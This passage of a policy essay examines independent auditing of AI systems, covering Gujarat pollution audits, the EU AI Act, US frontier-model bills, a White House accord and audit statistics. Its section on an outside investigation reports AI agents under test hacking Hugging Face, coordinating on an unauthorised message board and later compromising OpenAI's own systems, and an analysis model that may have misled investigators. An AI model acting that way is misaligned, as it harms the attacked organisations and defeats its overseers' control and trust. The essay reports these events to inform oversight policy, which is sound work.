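Raji and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is selective and that the reforms may depend on one another. For instance, access may help only if the auditor is independent. Some of the precedents are also discouraging. Public restaurant grades, for example, suffered from inflation and inconsistency and drew inspectors away from more serious hazards.

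### The outside investigation at OpenAI

A recent investigation shows how a company can shape outside scrutiny without paying for it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the investigation.

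| Subject | Terms |
|---|---|
| Investigators | Three researchers, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices |
| Scope | Seven agreed questions about events between 26 June and 13 July |
| Payment | No fee, but free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000 |
| Evidence | About 1,300 agent transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files; interviews with staff; no access to the main model involved |
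| Publication | OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the broad scope and terms |

Six of the seven questions closely matched ones that METR had already published for such investigations. OpenAI added the seventh, which asked whether the nature of the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The agreement excluded questions about whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach went, and whether OpenAI's planned fixes were adequate. It also excluded events after 13 July, although the agents continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after that date. Outsiders would need answers to the excluded questions to know whether OpenAI can prevent another attack.

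Within those limits, OpenAI was fairly open. The plan was for two days, but OpenAI invited the investigators back twice and gave them more data after they pointed out gaps. They reported unflattering results, including that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use the main model either, because it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident.

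The redactions are harder to assess. OpenAI removed some details of how the main model was trained and limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, compared with over 100 in the private version. METR states that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing else that was important to the conclusions. Readers have to trust the investigators on this, but the statement is useful, and other auditors should include one.

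METR also discloses that it depends on good relationships with AI companies, and that its investigators worried a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. They write that this affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their main findings. An auditor that refuses a fee may therefore still depend on the company for future invitations.

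The investigators also relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, for much of the analysis because they had too much material to read themselves. The same model accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and they could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. Rerunning part of the analysis with another company's model would have been a useful check, if OpenAI had allowed it.

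OpenAI published its own account on the same day, at 37 pages compared with the investigators' 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI writes that the outside assessment informed its analysis and that it engaged advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. METR and Redwood did not endorse OpenAI's account, though a reader could easily infer from this description that they had. Greenblatt (2026) explains in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication and that confirming its claims was outside their scope.

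Goyal and colleagues add that the incident did not trigger mandatory reporting under California's law on advanced AI, which defines reportable incidents narrowly. The investigators therefore had to rely largely on OpenAI's goodwill. An oversight board could instead have chosen the investigators, set the questions and settled disputes over redaction. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which has investigated crashes of self-driving cars, is a precedent.

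### A larger market for audits

The UK government's 2025 roadmap focuses on growing the AI assurance industry. The government estimates that the British market was worth £1.01 billion in 2024 and projects that it will exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if the country removes barriers to AI adoption. It hopes assurance will give businesses the confidence to adopt AI, and the roadmap also discusses ways to support high-quality providers.

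A growing market could bring in more auditors and more expertise, but its size is weak evidence of the quality of its audits. Gujarat had many auditors, who competed on price partly by skipping the measurements. The roadmap also gives third-party firms the roles of verifying AI systems independently and providing services to companies that lack the skills themselves. A firm that does both for the same client may end up judging its own advice.

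The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US non-profit, focuses more on how governments design such schemes in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (September 2026). It warns that a poor design could miss the harms that affect people most or "do more to protect AI companies than people". It describes several kinds of proposal now under discussion. The second column of the table applies the evidence from Gujarat and OpenAI to these proposals.

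| Proposal | Main concern about independence |
|---|---|
| Independent audits of particular uses of AI | Companies may choose the most lenient auditor |
| Private organisations that certify models | They may compete for clients by being lenient |
| A single independent or semi-independent testing body | Companies cannot shop around, but the body may depend on them for access |
| A government body that approves systems before release | It can have legal powers, but may rely on companies for expertise |
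| Outside assessors who work inside AI companies | They see more, but may become too close to the staff they assess |

Either of the first two designs could work if someone other than the company assigned and paid the auditor. This is compatible with the British roadmap's aim of a bigger market, since private firms could still do the audits. They would compete to get onto the list of qualified auditors rather than to please each client.

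### Cost, expertise and confidentiality

Companies object that independent audits are expensive. In Gujarat, the reforms cost roughly $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of about $7,300, mostly from lower pollution. Duflo and colleagues call these figures tentative, partly because they count only some of the cost of reducing pollution. But one study that Raji and colleagues cite found that listed US companies spent an average of $2.2 million complying with financial reporting rules under the law that created the PCAOB. A small provider of hiring tools could not afford that. A regulator could limit audit costs by defining the scope narrowly, charging larger companies more, and requiring independent audits only where errors could do serious harm.

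Scarce expertise is a harder problem. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, and more than enough were willing to take part, but few people can investigate a system as complex as OpenAI's. If only two firms could do a particular audit, random assignment would achieve little, and a board would hesitate to ban either one. Raji and colleagues want accreditation to be open to law firms, journalists and public-interest groups as well as academics. This would help with many audits, though perhaps not the most technical ones.

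Frequent changes of auditor also waste expertise, because each new auditor has to learn how the system works. Evidence from finance on compulsory rotation is mixed. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where learning about the client takes a lot of work. For the hiring tool, a new auditor every two or three years seems reasonable, while the auditor of a large online platform may need a longer term.

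Confidentiality justifies controlling who sees the evidence, but it is a weak reason to let the company choose the auditor. Every audit system that Raji and colleagues surveyed gives auditors some access to confidential information. The auditor can give the regulator a full report and publish a shorter one, much as the Food and Drug Administration releases only a summary of the evidence on a medical device. The PCAOB keeps some criticisms of audit firms private if the firms fix the problems within 12 months. This encourages firms to act quickly, but a similar rule for hiring tools would leave rejected applicants unaware that a faulty tool had assessed them. A hiring tool's impact ratios and the auditor's opinion reveal almost nothing about how the model works, so the provider has little reason to keep them secret.

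## When third-party assurance is warranted for high-risk systems

Independent audits cost money and take up scarce experts' time, so it makes sense to require them only for some systems. Whether a system warrants one depends on whether people need someone other than the provider to vouch for it, and on whether an outside auditor could find its faults and get someone to act on them.

### When internal audit is not enough

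Third-party assurance should be reserved for systems that could cause severe or hard-to-reverse harm. Customers can return the wrong shoes if a shop's website recommends them, but no refund or lawsuit can help a patient who dies of an infection that a risk score missed. Harm can also be hard to reverse because nobody notices it. A suitable applicant whom a hiring tool rejects loses less than that patient, but will probably never learn the reason and so can't challenge it.

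Another condition for third-party assurance is that the people at risk cannot judge the system themselves. An employer can test a hiring tool, ask the provider for documents and buy from another provider if the answers are poor, but an applicant sees only the decision in their own case, which is not enough to calculate a selection rate.

The last condition for third-party assurance is that the provider gains from a favourable audit result. A supermarket that forecasts its milk sales badly throws milk away, so it has good reason to test its own model honestly. The hiring tool's provider, by contrast, loses sales if an audit goes badly. The employer's internal audit is easier to trust on false positives, which cost it money, than on false negatives, which mostly harm applicants.

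A law should require independent audits only where all three of these conditions hold. A provider that bears its own losses can still make mistakes, but it can hire a consultant voluntarily.

### When an outside audit would work

The claim being audited must be testable. An auditor who has to assess something untestable, such as whether a tool "finds the best candidates", will probably end up checking that the provider has a procedure for finding them.

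The auditor also needs enough access to find a fault and enough independence to report it. In the Gujarat trial, auditors who knew how to measure pollution still reported false readings when the plants they audited chose and paid them.

If an audit finds a failure, someone must be required to act on it, for example by fixing the system or taking it out of use. Publishing the results sometimes creates enough pressure, as it did after the Gender Shades audit, but an employer in New York City can publish a poor impact ratio and keep using the audited tool.

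If people need outside assurance and no audit can provide it, a compulsory audit may make matters worse, because buyers and the public will take the certificate as reassurance. In that case, a regulator should restrict the system's use or delay its release until better tests exist.

### What a pass is worth

Suppose 200 of 1,000 systems are defective and an audit wrongly fails 10% of the 800 sound ones, so 720 sound systems pass. The value of a pass then depends on how many defective systems the audit catches.

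| Share of defective systems caught | Defective systems that pass | Defective share of the systems that pass | Defective share of the systems that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | 20/740 ≈ 2.7% | 180/260 ≈ 69% |
| 60% | 80 | 80/800 = 10% | 120/200 = 60% |
| 10% | 180 | 180/900 = 20% | 20/100 = 20% |

Before any audit, a buyer who picks a system at random has a 20% chance of getting a defective one. If the buyer picks from certified systems instead, an audit that catches 90% of defects cuts that chance to 2.7%. An audit that catches 10% gives 900 providers a certificate but leaves the chance at 20%, so its verdict carries no information about whether a system is defective.

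In general, if *d* is the share of systems that are defective, *c* the share of those that the audit catches and *f* the share of sound systems that it fails, the defective share of the systems that pass is

*d*(1 − *c*) / [*d*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *d*)(1 − *f*)].

This is lower than *d* only if *c* is greater than *f*, which means the audit must fail a larger share of defective systems than of sound ones.

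An audit's usefulness depends on *c*, the share of defective systems that the auditor reports. If an auditor finds 90% of the defective systems but reports only a third of those for fear of losing clients, *c* falls to 30%, and about 16% of the systems that pass are defective. Better technical methods would do little to improve such an audit.

Defects also have to be reasonably common. If only 20 of 1,000 systems were defective, an audit that caught 90% of them and wrongly failed 10% of the sound systems would stop 18 defective systems and 98 sound ones. That may be acceptable for a medical device that could kill people, but it would be hard to justify for a tool that sorts customer emails.

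An outside audit should get credit only for what it adds to the internal one. Suppose the providers' own teams have already found and fixed 120 of 200 defective systems. An outside auditor who runs new tests and catches 90% of the remaining 80 would miss eight, while one who only rereads the internal teams' results may miss all 80.

These rates are invented, but a regulator could estimate real ones by planting faults in copies of a hiring tool and asking auditors to find them. If the auditors found 27 of 30 planted faults, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate would run from about 73% to 98%. The estimate would apply only to the kinds of fault the regulator planted.

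### How the EU AI Act divides the work

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to show that a system meets the legal requirements before they sell it or put it into use. This procedure is called a conformity assessment. Sometimes the provider can do it alone. In other cases it needs a notified body, an independent organisation that an EU state has designated to carry out such assessments. Article 43 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, sets out when each option applies.

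| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Most listed uses, such as hiring, education and credit scoring | The provider, through "internal control" |
| Listed biometric systems, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
| Listed biometric systems, if it has not | A notified body |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Normally a notified body, under the law for that product |

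Under internal control, the provider checks its own quality management system, compares its technical documents with the Act's requirements, and confirms that it developed the system as the documents describe. It then signs a declaration of conformity. A notified body can also ask for the training and test data, run its own tests and, as a last resort, examine the trained model. The provider may choose any suitable notified body, so it has some room to shop around. However, notified bodies may not sell consultancy that would compromise their independence.

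AI in a regulated product counts as high-risk by this route only if the law for that product already requires an outside assessment. The Act therefore adds questions about AI to an existing assessment and rarely requires a new one.

None of these requirements applies to high-risk systems yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them because the harmonised standards were late. According to Cooley, the date for listed uses moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the date for AI in regulated products moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Cooley also gives a deadline of 2 August 2030 for systems meant for public authorities. In the 2024 text, that date covered systems already on the market.

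A provider that puts the hiring tool on the market before 2 December 2027 can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, unless it significantly changes the design, in which case they apply in full. This protects providers from having to rebuild old products, but it also gives them a reason to put off improvements.

The Regulation also moves most AI in machinery from the Act's direct requirements to machinery law. It narrows the definition of a "safety component", so AI that only assists users or improves a product's performance isn't automatically high-risk if its failure would endanger no one.

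### Arguments about self-assessment

The Act's preamble justifies internal control on the grounds that professional certifiers know product safety but have less experience with the different risks of the listed uses. The Act therefore limits their role at first. If a notified body had to assess every hiring and credit tool, useful systems might wait months for an assessment by people who had never examined one before. The provider knows its system best and can examine every part of it. It also remains responsible for the result. Authorities can demand its documents and data, and breaches of its duties can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, with the higher limit applying to large companies.

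However, the authorities usually act only after a system is in use, and they first have to find the problem. Applicants screened by the hiring tool are unlikely to complain about a bias they can't see, which is one reason New York City's complaint-based enforcement found so little. Random inspections would help, but if authorities inspected 10% of systems each year, a defective one would have only about a 41% chance of being inspected within five years (1 − 0.9⁵).

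A provider can also decide that its system falls outside the high-risk category, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The European Commission proposed to stop requiring these providers to register their systems in the EU's database. The Parliament and Council refused, Cooley reports, but agreed to simplify registration. The database at least gives authorities a list of providers whose reasoning they could check.

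The rule on biometric systems will also reduce the role of notified bodies over time. Once harmonised standards exist, a provider that follows them in full can assess its own system. Self-assessment makes sense if the standards are specific enough that a system could fail them, but it makes much less sense if they resemble the standard for DNA software.

Hiring tools meet all three conditions for outside assurance, and an outsider can test their impact ratios, so the main argument for leaving them to internal control is a shortage of assessors. The Act lets the Commission extend notified-body assessment to other listed uses after considering how well internal control has worked and how much capacity the notified bodies have.

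### US laws and bills on frontier models

Much of the new US legislation on audits concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. In July 2026 Illinois enacted the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which is the first state law to require third-party audits of AI models, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, from 1 January 2028, have an independent auditor check each year whether they are following it.

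The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, according to the software distributor Carahsoft's summary of the Illinois law. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days and send them to the state's attorney general and emergency management agency. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* adds that only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

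The Illinois law provides for regular audits, some public disclosure and an official who can act. But the developer hires the auditor and writes the framework it is audited against, so a developer with a modest framework could pass more easily than one that promised more. Audits of large online platforms in Europe have the same weakness.

Other states have focused first on the auditors. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes two California measures, one to develop standards for organisations that verify AI systems and one to set up a register of AI auditors and ban unregistered auditors from offering audits. Virginia has told a legislative commission to study how to license auditors. The coalition is an advocacy group that advised on the Illinois bill and testified in favour of stronger audit rules, so its account is sympathetic.

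The main proposal in Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would provide for federal oversight of frontier AI. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later substantial modifications. Developers' duties, including independent audits, would vary with their size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

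PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act*, an unofficial summary of a bill, describes licensed independent verifiers and an emergency power for the Commerce Secretary to suspend or limit models that pose an imminent catastrophic risk. It defines a catastrophe as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage. An audit under the bill could therefore lead to a model's withdrawal, a much stronger consequence than a $3 million fine.

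OpenAI supports the bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Developers may favor it for reasons besides safety, since one of its aims is to replace differing state rules with national standards. An earlier House draft would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A Senate draft would also override state laws, but it would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

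LegiScan, which tracks legislation, lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in a House committee. Unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed a two-page accord on frontier models. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks. The company monitors its models' capabilities and behaviour, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls, and an independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the problems are fixed.

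The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. In December the White House published deadlines, which are listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting. The deadline for hiring an auditor is therefore a month before the deadline for having standards to audit against, and there is no deadline for finishing an audit.

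If an auditor found a serious failure, the board committee would be the only body with a clear role in responding. The government task force that agreed the deadlines has no statutory authority, as Stan notes in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026). A determined board could stop a release, but its company would give up revenue while competitors carried on.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord also doesn't define who may act as an auditor or what independence means. Two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of conflicts of interest and outside checks on auditors' work.

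Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance, and other commentators have similar interests. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an auditor of technology companies calls for rules on auditors, partly to stop careless firms from undercutting careful ones. *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Smith, Link and colleagues, 2026) is advice to company boards from EY, which also sells assurance. Such firms benefit from any rule that makes audits compulsory, and established firms also benefit if qualification requirements for auditors keep out new competitors.

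That is a reason to check their argument, but it holds up well. The evidence from Gujarat also supports tighter rules on auditors, and the researchers who produced it don't sell audits.

### Applying the conditions to three systems

The same system usually needs more than one kind of check, because an outside auditor can support some claims about it and not others.

| System | Claims that an outside auditor could support | Work for internal audit | Decisions for a regulator |
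|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring tool | The impact ratios at one employer's threshold; that the training records match the clients' files | Testing changes to the data before release; rescoring old applications every week | Which employers need an audit; the lowest acceptable ratio |
| Hospital risk score | The share of cases the score misses at a named hospital and threshold | Choosing the threshold; tracking the number of alerts | Whether the provider may sell the score; corrections at every hospital |
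| Frontier language model | That the developer ran the tests and applied the controls it had promised | Testing throughout training; monitoring the model in use | How much risk is acceptable; whether to block or suspend a model |

#### The hiring tool

The case for an outside auditor is strong when a hiring tool handles many applications. An auditor can use the employer's log to support claims about impact ratios, but usually not claims about how many suitable applicants the tool rejects.

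For small employers, a separate audit may provide very little assurance. Suppose a fifth of tools are defective. In the long run, they select 30% of women and 50% of men, a ratio of 0.6, while the other tools select half of each group. If a tool fails only when the whole 95% interval for the ratio is below 0.8, an audit of 100 women and 100 men will catch about a third of the defective tools. Almost no sound tools will fail, but about 14% of the tools that pass the audit will still be defective, down from 20% before it. With 1,000 people in each group, the audit would catch nearly all the defective tools. Auditing the provider once, using data from many employers and showing results at each threshold, would be better than making every small employer buy its own audit.

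Internal audit is better at catching a fault like the one in the cleaning script before anybody uses the model. The regulator has to find employers that are avoiding the audit. It also has to decide what ratio is too low, since neither the provider nor its auditor has the authority to decide that for applicants.

#### A hospital risk score

Third-party audits are probably best suited to risk scores for hospital patients. Errors can kill, patients can't judge the score themselves, and the developer wants to sell it. Unlike an employer screening job applicants, a hospital finds out what happened to the people with low scores, so an auditor can count the cases that the score missed. University researchers did this for a sepsis model and found it much less accurate than its developer had reported.

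To estimate the share of missed cases to within about five percentage points, an auditor needs the records of up to 385 patients who had the condition. If 5% of patients have it, finding that many means collecting about 7,700 records. A large hospital can supply these in a few months, but a small one may have to share an audit with similar hospitals.

Hospital staff still have to choose the threshold and watch the alerts between audits. An accurate score doesn't necessarily help patients. To find out whether it saves lives, hospitals would need to compare wards that use it with similar wards that don't, ideally in a randomised trial.

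Of the three, only a regulator can make the provider correct a fault everywhere. In the EU, software that informs diagnosis or treatment generally needs assessment by a notified body under medical device law, so the AI Act's division of work fits the conditions well in this case.

#### A frontier language model

Frontier models have the strongest need for outside assurance and the weakest tests. Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that outside assessors could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in wider expertise, but that it remains very hard to build evaluations that measure what they are meant to. The models are also changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, according to Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

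An auditor can check fairly well whether a developer did what it promised. For instance, the auditor can confirm that the developer tested the same version it released, that the staff who could stop the release saw the results, and that the safeguards were switched on. These claims are about records and settings, so false ones leave evidence.

The claim that a model won't help anyone build a weapon is much harder to support. Suppose an auditor makes 3,000 attempts to get dangerous instructions and the model refuses every time. Even if real requests resemble the auditor's, the model could still comply with up to 0.1% of them, or 1,000 in every million, at 95% confidence. Real attackers will also try things the auditor didn't think of. The auditor should therefore report what the tests covered and that they found no failure, which is closer to limited assurance than to a statement that the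 model is safe.

Internal teams have to do most of the testing, because they can work on the model during training and repeat the tests after every change. A regulator that can demand access and stop a release should then decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable for people who never agreed to it. Neither the developer nor an auditor it pays is well placed to make that decision, and a private auditor has no power to enforce it. The FRONTIER Act and the Senate draft would give the US government some of the power such a regulator needs, but the White House accord does not.
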